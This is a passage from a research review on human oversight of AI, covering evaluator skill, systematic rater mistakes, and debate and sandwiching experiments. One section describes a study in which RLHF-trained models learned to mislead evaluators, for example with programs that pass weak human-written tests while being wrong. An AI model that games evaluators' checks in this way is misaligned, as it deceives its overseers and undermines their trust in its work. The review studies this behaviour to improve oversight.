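Overconfidence outside one's own field is related, but the evidence for it is weaker. Kahneman and Klein give the example of financial analysts, who may be good at judging a company's commercial prospects but unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. The two questions seem to be in the same field, so neither the analysts nor their clients can easily see where the skill ends. Many people might similarly trust a chemist on a question about biochemistry, though not on one about contract law. Experimenters who use experts from neighboring fields as novices should therefore check for misplaced confidence as well as missing knowledge.

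### Which mistakes shrink, persist or grow

The table below gives a rough classification. No single study has compared all these mistakes across the same range of skill.

| Mistake | Change with increasing skill | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions and faulty procedures | Shrinks | Tests in physics and arithmetic |
| Failing to tell right answers from wrong ones | Shrinks | Tests of grammar and reasoning |
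| Judging an answer by its tone | Probably shrinks | Experts can judge the content instead |
| Overestimating one's understanding of a mechanism | Persists | Studies of novices and experts |
| Fixation on a familiar solution | Persists, but shrinks near the top | Chess experiments |
| Underestimating what novices find hard | Grows | Predictions of novices' performance |
| Applying old rules after they change | Probably grows | Experiments with tax rules and bridge |
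| Overconfidence outside one's field | Unclear, may grow | Examples from professional work |

Fixation probably doesn't decline steadily as skill increases, and players between beginner and grandmaster may be the most vulnerable. A beginner who has never heard of a smothered mate can't fixate on it, while a grandmaster knows it but can still consider other moves. An experiment that tested only complete novices and the best experts available could miss a mistake that most professionals would make, because both groups might avoid it.

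### A flawed argument about a conveyor belt

Suppose sand falls straight down onto a conveyor belt at 10 kilograms per second, and the belt moves at a steady 2 meters per second. A model is asked how much extra power the motor needs because of the sand. Its answer is 20 watts, on the grounds that each second's sand gains ½ × 10 × 2² = 20 joules of kinetic energy and, since energy is conserved, the motor must supply exactly that much.

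The correct answer is 40 watts. Each second, the belt has to bring 10 kilograms of sand up to 2 meters per second, which takes a force of 20 newtons. To exert that force at 2 meters per second, the motor needs 20 × 2 = 40 watts. The sand gains 20 joules of kinetic energy per second, and friction turns the other 20 into heat as the sand slips on the belt before reaching the belt's speed.

A novice can check the arithmetic and confirm in a textbook that energy is conserved. Both are correct, so the argument seems sound. An honest debater might then explain that the belt pushes the sand forward only while the sand is slipping, and that afterward the sand keeps moving at a steady speed without a push. A novice who thinks that motion requires a constant push might take this true statement as proof that the debater is wrong. More quotations may not help unless one addresses that belief.

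A physicist wouldn't make that mistake, but could treat the question as a familiar conservation-of-energy problem and overlook the heat. The method works for many similar problems, the calculation is correct, and the answer is about the right size. Like the chess players, the physicist might look again and still consider only the familiar solution. A physicist who remembered the problem from a course would avoid the error, and others would probably see it as soon as a debater mentioned the heat.

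The two evaluators therefore need different help. The novice needs a lesson about force and motion, perhaps with the example of a puck sliding on ice. The physicist already knows this and would do better to solve the problem by a method that doesn't use energy before seeing the model's answer. That would be useless to a novice who doesn't know a second method.

If researchers tested only novices, they might conclude that the lesson was an excellent oversight method. But it might do nothing to help physicists oversee a system stronger than themselves, since physicists don't have the misconception it corrects. They might have other misconceptions about ideas the system understands better, but nobody could prepare the right lesson without knowing what those ideas were.

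A protocol is more likely to carry over from one group to the other if it targets a mistake that both make. For example, it could require evaluators to explain step by step how the belt brings the sand up to speed before they accept an answer. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became less sure of their understanding when they tried to explain a mechanism, and the illusion of understanding affects experts too. Trying to explain the belt might help the physicist notice the slipping and the novice realize that they can't judge the argument. This is only a suggestion, since evaluators could become less certain without finding the error. Researchers could test it by giving both groups the same questions.

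### Training on evaluators' mistakes

Systematic mistakes become more serious when developers train a model on evaluators' judgments. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a reward model can learn a shared misconception as easily as a true preference. If most evaluators had the subtraction bug, training would teach the model to answer 144.

Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment was an early attempt to measure this effect, using models that are now long out of date. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. They judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether a model had written them before or after RLHF. When the reward model was trained on general preferences between chatbot answers, the rate of wrong approvals on passage questions rose from 46.7%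 to 70.2%. On programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Nine of the ten programmers became less accurate, even though they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

The programming task shows how a model can learn to exploit what evaluators fail to check. Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing two easy tests because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The trained model never saw the evaluators' tests, but its wrong programs could still pass them. In one case, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluators' tests caught only the untrained model's mistake. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model misled people much less often.

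Researchers dispute how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the setup may account for much of the result. In the passage task, the reward model didn't receive the passage, and the model in training usually received too little of it to work out the answer. It could therefore increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When they fixed this in one of the three setups and made other changes, including using a newer model, training raised accuracy to about 70%. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward model's information on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

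The criticism is convincing for the passage task, so the experiment is poor evidence that RLHF usually makes models misleading. It only illustrates that a model may learn to pass an evaluator's check without being right, if training rewards passing and being right is difficult or impossible. Wen and colleagues didn't compare evaluators of different skill, but the same thing could happen with experts. A model trained on physicists' approval would gain little from appealing to beginners' misconceptions, but it might learn to make wrong answers look like solutions to familiar kinds of problem.

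AISI treats systematic rater error as a question of how to design the evaluation process. In its research agenda, it asks whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident raters, combine several people's judgments, let raters discuss their answers or give them more time. It also asks whether people with weak AI assistants ignore the assistants' help or follow it too readily.

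The answers probably depend on which mistakes the raters make. Combining judgments should reduce random errors, but it could strengthen a misconception that most raters share. Discussion might help if one person knows a method that the others have overlooked. Extra time may not reduce fixation much, since the chess players had unlimited time and still missed the shorter win. Giving more weight to confident raters would have made sense in McIntosh and colleagues' experiment, where people who did worse were less confident. It could make the combined judgment worse on the conveyor belt problem, where a physicist might be very confident in the wrong answer. Developers would first have to test raters on questions with known answers to find out how well each person's confidence matches their accuracy on different kinds of question.

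## How to measure an evaluator's skill

Researchers need to test evaluators' skill directly. Job titles, degrees, years of experience and self-ratings are easier to collect, but they are weak guides to how well evaluators will do.

### Titles, experience and self-ratings

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) studied 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health at six workshops. After brief introductions, participants rated from 0 to 10 how well they expected themselves and each other to answer factual questions about their field. Self-ratings agreed closely with colleagues' ratings (correlation 0.85), even at workshops where most people hadn't met before. People with more experience got higher ratings. But the ratings were a poor guide to how accurately people answered, and none of the correlations between the two was statistically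 significant.

Status may still be of some use. After participants had discussed the questions, higher-rated people were at least slightly more accurate at five of the six workshops. Each workshop had only five to ten questions, so luck could hide much of a real relationship. But participants' agreement about who the experts were clearly wasn't good evidence that they were right. In a similar exercise with 76 people, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in accuracy by title, employer or age.

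In medicine, long experience sometimes goes with worse performance. *Systematic review* (Choudhry et al., 2005) found that in 32 of 62 evaluations, doctors' performance declined with years in practice on every outcome. A later review, *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality*, found no clear link between experience and overall quality, although more experienced doctors, particularly surgeons, provided safer care. Specialized training may be a better guide to skill. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, formal qualifications and confidence predicted how well people recognized moisture damage around a wound, but work experience didn't.

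Self-ratings also depend on whom people compare themselves with. *Human Cognitive Neuroscience as It Is Taught* describes a test of research methods. People with a background in methods who called themselves "no expert" scored 86%, higher than self-described experts from biology (83%) and psychology (79%). PhD students and postdoctoral researchers both averaged 74%, so a study that used those titles as two skill levels would have had no gap in average score between them.

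### Proficiency scales and representative tasks

Hoffman (2023), in *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, criticizes researchers who divide people into novices and experts, or who treat anyone with ten years in a job as an expert. He prefers a proficiency scale based on medieval craft guilds. The table shows the fullest version of this scale, with rough examples from physics.

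| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Knows nothing about the field | Someone who has never studied physics |
| Novice | Has had a little exposure to it | A reader of popular science |
| Initiate | Has begun introductory training | A first-year student |
| Apprentice | Is training beyond the introductory level | A PhD student |
| Journeyman | Works competently without supervision | A working physicist |
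| Expert | Is unusually accurate and can handle rare or difficult cases | A leading specialist |
| Master | Is an expert who also teaches others or sets the field's standards | A specialist whose methods others adopt |

On this scale, the PhD students who served as experts in Chi and colleagues' sorting study were apprentices.

Hoffman recommends placing people on the scale using at least two, and ideally three, of five kinds of evidence: detailed career interviews, professional achievements or licenses, performance on familiar tasks, colleagues' accounts of whom they go to for help, and close study of what people know and how they reason. In his research on weather forecasters, those identified as experts had spent more time forecasting, knew more about the field, and were 85% accurate at predicting summer thunderstorms, which is difficult.

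It is sensible to use several measures of an evaluator's skill, and at least one should be performance, because the others can agree without being independent. At Burgman and colleagues' workshops, peers' opinions of an expert largely followed the expert's experience, so a long career and a good reputation weren't two independent signs of skill.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson identified experts mainly by their performance, looking for people who consistently do better on tasks that capture the essence of a field. In *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise*, he notes that people whose colleagues consider them experts sometimes do no better than novices. The representative task for an evaluator is judging a model's answers, so an exam that asks people to produce their own answers measures only part of the relevant skill.

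### Consistency without an answer key

Measuring accuracy requires known answers, but for tasks such as grading essays or reviewing research proposals there may be none. *Performance-based assessment of expertise* proposes the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index for such cases. The idea is that a good judge responds differently to different cases, but similarly to the same case when it comes up again:

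CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here means only that a judge's ratings differ from case to case, whether or not the differences are correct. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) measures it as the mean square between cases, which shows how far apart the average ratings of the cases are. The paper measures inconsistency as the mean square between repetitions, which shows how much the ratings of a single case vary.

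Suppose a judge rates three solutions twice each on a scale from 1 to 10. The sound solution gets 8 and 10, a slightly flawed one gets 5 and 7, and a badly flawed one gets 2 and 4. The averages are 9, 6 and 3, so the mean square between cases is 18. Each rating is one point from its solution's average, so the mean square between repetitions is 2. The index is 18 / 2 = 9. A second judge rates the same solutions 5 and 9, 4 and 8, and 3 and 7, which gives an index of 2 / 8 = 0.25. With many cases, ratings unrelated to the cases give an index of about 1.

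Suppose a third judge gets the ratings backwards, giving the sound solution 2 and 4 and the badly flawed one 8 and 10. This judge's index is also 9, as is that of someone who consistently rates solutions by length, if the lengths happen to fall in the same order. A high index is therefore "necessary but not sufficient" for skill, as Weiss and colleagues put it. This is a serious limitation for research on oversight. The index can't detect systematic mistakes, so a child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one would score very well.

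Weiss and colleagues tested the CWS index on tasks with known answers. When 20 students did difficult mental arithmetic, their rankings by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46. For 12 golfers putting toward a target, the correlation was 0.68, although the index used only how far the ball traveled. Comparing each person with the group's average response worked better, with correlations of 0.70 for the students and 0.89 for the golfers, but this method fails when most of the group shares a misconception.

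Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins got a less encouraging result in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*. Pilots, student pilots and geography students rated the risk in various weather scenarios, and their CWS scores didn't differ significantly between the groups or increase with flying experience. Experience may not make people better at this task, or the index may not measure what pilots learn. It's hard to tell which without an answer key, so the index is better for identifying unreliable evaluators than for certifying good ones.

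### One scale for evaluator, model and expert

With known answers, researchers can use item response theory, the statistical theory behind many exams, to put people, models and questions on one scale. Its simplest version is the Rasch model:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

Someone whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Suppose an evaluator has an ability of −1, a model has an ability of 1 and an expert has an ability of 2. On a question of difficulty 0, their chances are about 27%, 73% and 88%. On a question of difficulty 3, they are about 2%, 12% and 27%. The difference between the evaluator and the model falls from 46 percentage points to 10, although their abilities haven't changed. Differences in accuracy between an evaluator and a model are therefore hard to compare across two sets of questions unless the sets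 are equally difficult.

Chess Elo ratings use the same formula in different units. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). One unit of ability in the Rasch model equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, so the two-unit gap between the evaluator and the model is about 347 points. A chess player with that advantage would score 88% against the weaker player. When the evaluator and the model answer a question and only one is correct, it will be the model 88% of the time, however difficult the question is.

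Researchers estimate these numbers by giving everyone the same questions and finding the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. *AUDITA* (2026) does this for people and AI models answering questions about audio recordings. It uses a version of the formula with an extra parameter for how sharply each question separates strong from weak respondents.

The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every ability and difficulty changes none of the predictions (*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, 2026). An ability of 1 in one study therefore can't be compared with an ability of 1 in another unless the studies share some questions or respondents. Even then, all the estimates may change if the people tested are very different (*Artificiality's First Exam*, 2026).

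Multiple-choice questions need a correction because people can guess. If someone who doesn't know the answer has a probability c of guessing it, the formula becomes

P(correct) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

If evaluators who don't know the answer guess at random among four options, c is 0.25, and the chances of 27%, 73% and 88% rise to 45%, 80% and 91%. The gaps between them shrink although the abilities are the same.

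The correction makes a large difference for GPQA, where experts scored 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. Removing random guesses lowers these scores to about 53% and 12%. If all the questions were equally hard, the skill gap would be about 2.1 units, or 370 Elo points, compared with 1.3 units, or 220 points, without the correction. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) notes that the true value of c is often lower than random guessing would give. One likely reason is that plausible wrong answers attract people who don't know the right one.

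A single ability score also assumes that the same questions are hard for everyone. Suppose half of a test covers chemistry facts and the other half requires reading diagrams. The model gets 90% of the fact questions and 50% of the diagram questions right, for a total of 70%. The evaluator gets 30% of the fact questions and 80% of the diagram questions right, for a total of 55%. The model has the higher total, even though the evaluator is much better at reading diagrams.

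If the evaluator answered the diagram questions and left the factual ones to the model, together they would score 85%. Researchers could mistake this for successful oversight, even though the evaluator had not supervised the model on anything beyond their own ability. To avoid this mistake, researchers can estimate ability separately for each kind of question and check how often unaided evaluators are right when the model is wrong.

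### Doing a task and judging it

People can sometimes recognize a good answer they couldn't have produced, and good performers can miss other people's mistakes. In *Don't overthink it*, participants looked for errors in diagrams of business processes. High-performing experts were no better at finding errors than underperforming ones, but they did better on diagrams that had no errors, possibly because they were more inclined to say a diagram was correct.

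Signal detection theory separates this inclination from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It measures discrimination with a number called d′:

d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of 0.

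Suppose a model is right 75% of the time. An evaluator who accepts every answer scores 75%, the deferral baseline, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The table compares this evaluator with two others. The last column counts three points for each wrong answer accepted and one for each right answer rejected.

| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | d′ | Cost per 100 answers |
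|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 75% | 0 | 75 |
| Trusting | 90% | 60% | 77.5% | 1.03 | 52.5 |
| Skeptical | 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.05 | 45 |

The trusting and skeptical evaluators are almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the skeptical evaluator is less accurate than someone who accepts everything, because most of the answers are right and the skeptical evaluator rejects many of those. An experiment that reported only accuracy would rank the skeptical evaluator last of the three, even though this evaluator is the best if accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one.

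The table also shows how hard it is to improve on deferral. Weather services use a "skill score" to measure how much a forecaster adds to a baseline forecast based only on climate records, which is often right. By the same method, the trusting evaluator gains 2.5 of the 25 percentage points available above deferral, a skill score of 10%. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, this evaluator, who has a d′ of 1.03, could reach only about 78% accuracy by changing how readily they accept answers. Someone with a d′ of 2 could reach about 87%.

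The same calculation helps interpret earlier results. The clinician who judged medical exam solutions in *FindTheFlaws* accepted 92% of the correct solutions and 56% of the flawed ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.25. The clinician could partly tell correct solutions from flawed ones, but accepted too many.

Deferring to the AI also makes skill harder to measure. Peh and colleagues, who study tests on which candidates may use AI, treat deferral like guessing on a multiple-choice exam. If people who can't do a task submit the AI's answer, their chance of getting it right, c, is the probability that the AI is right. A test then needs about (1 + c) / (1 − c) times as many questions to measure ability as precisely as it would without AI. That is three times as many if the AI is right half the time, seven times if it is right 75% of the time, and 39 times if it is right 95% of the time.

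Someone with no skill may have a better strategy than accepting everything. Peh and colleagues simulated candidates who pasted a task into an AI system and sent back its reply unchanged, and ten of 16 tasks seemed safe from this strategy. Only three of those ten remained safe in every condition against the strongest low-effort strategies the researchers could construct, such as passing each new message to the AI. The researchers used only one model and are developing a commercial test, but the problem also applies to experiments on oversight. In a debate, for instance, always choosing the side with more verified quotations might be a better baseline than chance.

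### Whether judging skill transfers

If good judges in one field are also good in others, researchers could identify them using questions with known answers, then rely on them for questions nobody can answer yet. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* compares this approach to the Good Judgment Project, in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that some amateurs forecast world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years and did even better in teams. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters' accuracy for at least a year.

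Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" for debate. They suggested that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer between fields even where knowledge doesn't.

Some evidence supports treating this as a separate skill. Peh and colleagues cite Riedl and Weidmann (2026), who found that people's ability to work with AI is distinct from their ability to work alone. But they also cite a long-standing finding that performance on one practical task only weakly predicts performance on another. Parrish and colleagues kept the better half of their judges in their second experiment, and debate still didn't help, so choosing good judges may not be enough even within one domain.

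None of these studies had the same people judge debates in several fields, so whether judging skill transfers between fields is still largely unknown. The superforecasters are encouraging because they predicted many different events. However, they eventually learned the outcomes and could use them to improve, whereas people overseeing a superhuman system might never find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

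A direct experiment would have the same people judge model answers in law, physics and medicine, and check whether those with a high d′ in one subject also had a high d′ in the others. The test in each subject would have to be long, to reduce the effect of luck on scores. If luck caused half the variation in scores on each test, even a perfect correlation between the underlying skills would appear as only 0.5.

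Irving and Askell also wanted ways to identify good judges without an answer key, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of people who had more time. Researchers could use the same experiment to check whether such methods, or a high CWS index, identify the people with the best discrimination.

### A practical set of tests

An experiment on oversight could measure its evaluators' skill in four ways.

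In a pretest, evaluators answer questions from the domain without help, and the model and the experts answer the same questions. With 40 four-option questions of suitable difficulty, the margin of error for one person is about 0.8 units of ability, or 140 Elo points. This is precise enough to confirm a two-unit gap between an evaluator and a much stronger model, but not to rank evaluators who are close together. Researchers who choose novices for their low scores should retest them on new questions to allow for regression to the mean. Evaluators should also judge some sample answers, because answering questions and judging answers are different skills.

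**Repeated items.** Experimenters show evaluators some of the model's answers again a few days later, slightly reworded. If an evaluator often changes their verdict, the protocol may have little effect on their accuracy until their judgments become more stable. Evaluators who recognize an answer may repeat their earlier verdict from memory, which would make them seem more consistent than they are.

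**Confidence reports.** After reading each answer, evaluators give a probability that it is right. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the CWS index and to find how often a right answer gets a higher probability than a wrong one. This happens 50% of the time if the evaluator can't tell them apart, and about 77% with a d′ of 1.03.

It's better to ask evaluators how confident they are in each answer than to give them a general questionnaire. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* (Double, 2025) found that people who said they were good at monitoring their own accuracy tended to be worse at it. Researchers also need to check how informative confidence is at each skill level, because *Face matching and metacognition* and the studies of the Dunning-Kruger effect found that confidence was a better guide to accuracy for more skilled people.

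The deferral baseline is how accurate evaluators would be if they accepted every answer. Researchers record it and compare it with any other easy strategy that might work. They also need enough wrong answers to measure discrimination (d′). A model that is right 95% of the time makes only ten mistakes in 200 questions, and an evaluator who catches all ten would have an infinite d′. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number caught and 1 to the total, which gives 10.5 out of 11.

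Including more of the model's wrong answers would give a more precise measurement. But evaluators who notice that half the answers are wrong will probably become more suspicious than with a model that is usually right. Their d′ might still carry over to ordinary use, but how often they accept answers probably wouldn't.

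## What experiments found with evaluators of different skill

Researchers could use good measures of skill to find out how skilled an evaluator must be before a protocol helps. Experiments so far cover only parts of the range from novice to expert, but several include people who differ in knowledge, confidence or beliefs.

### The threshold hypothesis

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier that can help judges reason better than they could alone. A judge who can check facts but doesn't know where to look can rely on an honest debater to point them out. A biased judge who is willing to reconsider can drop the bias once a debater exposes it. But if a judge readily accepts anything that supports an existing bias, the best way to win may be to tell a convincing falsehood. Irving and Askell therefore suspected that debate would make judgments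 worse when the judge's ability is below some threshold.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a debate consists of five exchanges, and the judge sides with whoever seems to win most of them. A judge who independently picks the right side of each exchange 60% of the time will reach the right verdict about 68% of the time. If misleading arguments lower the 60% to 40%, the verdict will be right only about 32% of the time. Adding more exchanges makes the verdict more accurate if the judge is right on each exchange more than 50% of the time, and less accurate if the judge is right less often than that. Real debates may not work like this, since a single checkable fact can outweigh everything else.

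Irving and Askell worried that there might be a wide middle range in which debate neither clearly helps nor clearly harms. They also worried that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would fall short on many of them. And they didn't know which side of the threshold most people are on.

### Bowman and colleagues' experiment

In the first sandwiching experiment, Bowman and colleagues didn't use debate but let people question a chat assistant however they liked. Five people answered MMLU exam questions, and another five answered questions about QuALITY stories, with five minutes for each question. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then a different 100 without it, so any benefit from practice would have favored the unaided condition.

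The table shows the accuracy of the people and the model. The combined vote gives more weight to confident answers. The expert figure for MMLU is an estimate of what a committee of specialists could achieve.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, after five solved examples | 61.9% | not tested |
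| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten percentage points higher than the model's best score on both tasks. But on MMLU, the combined vote of unaided people matched the model's best score. The participants evidently knew different things, and pooling their knowledge closed the gap between people and the model that the experiment was supposed to study.

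The model also raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The combined vote reached its maximum confidence of 99% on most questions, but it was right on only 81% of those questions in MMLU and 88% in QuALITY.

All these figures exclude one person per task, whom Bowman and colleagues dropped for being too skilled. Without help, the person dropped from MMLU scored 84%, while the other four averaged 57%. The person dropped from QuALITY scored 89%, while the others averaged 49%. Gaps that large on 100 questions can't be luck, though the researchers couldn't completely rule out cheating.

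With all five participants, the unaided averages would have been 62.6% and 56.7%, still below the model's best scores, so the exclusion didn't create the model's advantage over people. The exclusion was also reasonable because a sandwiching experiment needs overseers who are less skilled than the model, and someone who scores 84% isn't less skilled than a model that scores 66%.

But excluding the two highly skilled people makes the experiment much less useful for studying the threshold, because they were the only ones at a clearly different level of skill. The model might have helped them a little or led them to abandon right answers. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that removing them made it harder to notice cases where the model's help fails. They could have reported those two people's results separately.

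### Answering what one knows and deferring otherwise

Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped them. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found little evidence of this on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. They were most accurate when they sent no messages, and less accurate when they restarted the conversation at least once. A replication with a stronger model found the same pattern. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

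Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants often answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The transcripts can't prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions. Cross-examination could therefore have helped even if longer conversations more often ended in a wrong answer.

Still, the strategy would be enough to explain the result, as a rough calculation illustrates. (It is not from either paper.) Let k be the share of questions that a person knows, and suppose they guess among four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then

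k + (1 − k) × 0.25 = 0.572,

so k is about 0.43. If they accept the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right 57.2% of the time, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756.

This gives 75.6%, and the participants scored 75.4%. They could have reached that score without ever noticing an error in the model's reasoning.

The calculation assumes that the model is as accurate on questions the person doesn't know as on those they do, but questions that are easy for people may also be easy for models. If the model were right on 70% of the questions the person knows, it would have to be right on only about 48% of the others, and the strategy would yield 70% accuracy. The strategy also requires people to recognize when they know something. But careful questioning can get better answers from the model. If the model were right 65.6% of the time, the strategy would yield 80%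 accuracy. The near-perfect match is therefore partly luck, but the strategy could plausibly account for most or all of the gain.

If m is the model's accuracy, the strategy beats the model by k(1 − m). This gain shrinks as the model improves, and also as questions get harder and people know fewer answers. The table shows the accuracy of someone who uses the strategy, with the gain in parentheses.

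| Model's accuracy | Person knows 43% of answers | Person knows 10% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | 75.6% (+18.4 points) | 61.5% (+4.3) |
| 75% | 85.7% (+10.7) | 77.5% (+2.5) |
| 90% | 94.3% (+4.3) | 91.0% (+1.0) |
| 95% | 97.1% (+2.1) | 95.5% (+0.5) |

With a superhuman system, people would know almost nothing that the system didn't, and the gain would disappear.

Recchia and colleagues point out that the strategy is a poor explanation for the QuALITY results, because nobody knows an obscure story in advance or can read all of it in five minutes. Participants on that task asked the model for quotations, or searched the story for distinctive words from its answers. Checking answers this way is closer to real oversight, and the results are better evidence that people can supervise a model if they can recognize the relevant passage when they find it.

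### Harder questions and a better model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer from memory. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, and each had two options. The model's own answers were right 75% of the time, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

In the first experiment, 192 people answered one question from each subject. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for a median of about seven minutes, and then gave new probabilities. They couldn't search the web. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still significantly below the model's 75%.

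They also did worse than if they had answered the questions they knew and deferred on the rest. With two options, an initial accuracy of 55% implies that people knew about 10% of the answers, so that strategy would have given 77.5% accuracy.

The model was wrong on one of each person's four questions, and people ended up with the right answer in 72 of those 192 cases. But their overall accuracy was 71%, so they also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Since right answers were three times as common, they lost about 103 correct answers to gain 72. Treating all the participants as one evaluator gives a d′ of only about 0.6. Even with the best balance between trust and skepticism, someone with that d′ would score barely above the 75% they would get by accepting every answer.

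Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations to find out what had helped. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 had argued for the right answer this time. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself, combined several pieces of information, or both. Most of the others were accidents, such as a person selecting the opposite of the answer they intended.

Half of the participants could also read short arguments from the model for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the rest, but the overall difference was not significant. The arguments did help when the model's own answer was wrong, probably because they made people less willing to follow it. That result came from an exploratory analysis and needs replication.

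Incentives made no detectable difference. Half of the participants knew they could earn £6 if imitating their questioning made another model at least ten percentage points more accurate. Nobody earned it, though one person's long conversations raised the model's accuracy to 84.9%. Because the reward was so indirect, this was a weak test of whether paying people for right answers would help.

Tests of reasoning predicted accuracy only weakly. The correlation was 0.25 for numeracy, 0.15 for syllogisms, and not significant for two other tests. But four questions are far too few to measure a person's skill. If people's true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, even a perfect measure of it would correlate with their scores at only about 0.4. Numeracy may therefore be more useful for choosing evaluators than it seems.

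### Twenty minutes of research

The second experiment gave people far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. They gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and its reasoning, and then searched the web for about 20 minutes without using AI. Half also received six research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer.

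People with the suggestions scored 73%, people without them scored 74%, and GPT-4 scored 75%. The participants were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. They did about 1,700 hours of research in total if everyone used the full 20 minutes.

Research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, on average, even when it was wrong. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed" the answer and concluded that it must be correct. Another checked each suggested point, found that it agreed with GPT-4, and took this as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence for what one already believes. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

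Better incentives didn't make the suggestions helpful. The first 67 participants earned a flat $17.50 per question, and those with the suggestions did slightly worse than those without. The other 39 could also earn $15 for almost every right answer and had more time for research, though few used it. In this second group, accuracy was about the same with the suggestions (75%) as without them (74%).

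Professional experience in medicine or law didn't predict success. This is weak evidence about experts, because few participants had such experience and a medical background doesn't help with a question about contracts.

Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for the others. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%.

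This could mean that GPT-4's answers helped weak researchers and held back strong ones, the opposite of what the threshold hypothesis predicts for debate. But the group was very small, and Recchia and colleagues didn't assign people to it at random.

Both experiments tested simple protocols. A debate over several rounds might do better, and experts might be less prone to confirmation bias because they can evaluate the answers more easily. But these experiments set a higher standard than the debate studies with hidden stories, because the adviser gave the answer it thought was right, which researchers call open consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a protocol had helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a frontier model.

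### Evaluators with different beliefs

Evaluators also differ in what they already believe. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared 34 people who held mainstream views about COVID-19 with 34 skeptics. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. Over three rounds, participants could question either two copies of GPT-4o that argued for opposite answers or a single copy that argued for a randomly assigned answer.

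| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven percentage points, while consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and skeptics more accurate. Final accuracy was therefore 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy for mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher for skeptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasize that mainstream judges benefited most, based on this comparison, but the difference between the groups comes almost entirely from the effect of consultancy.

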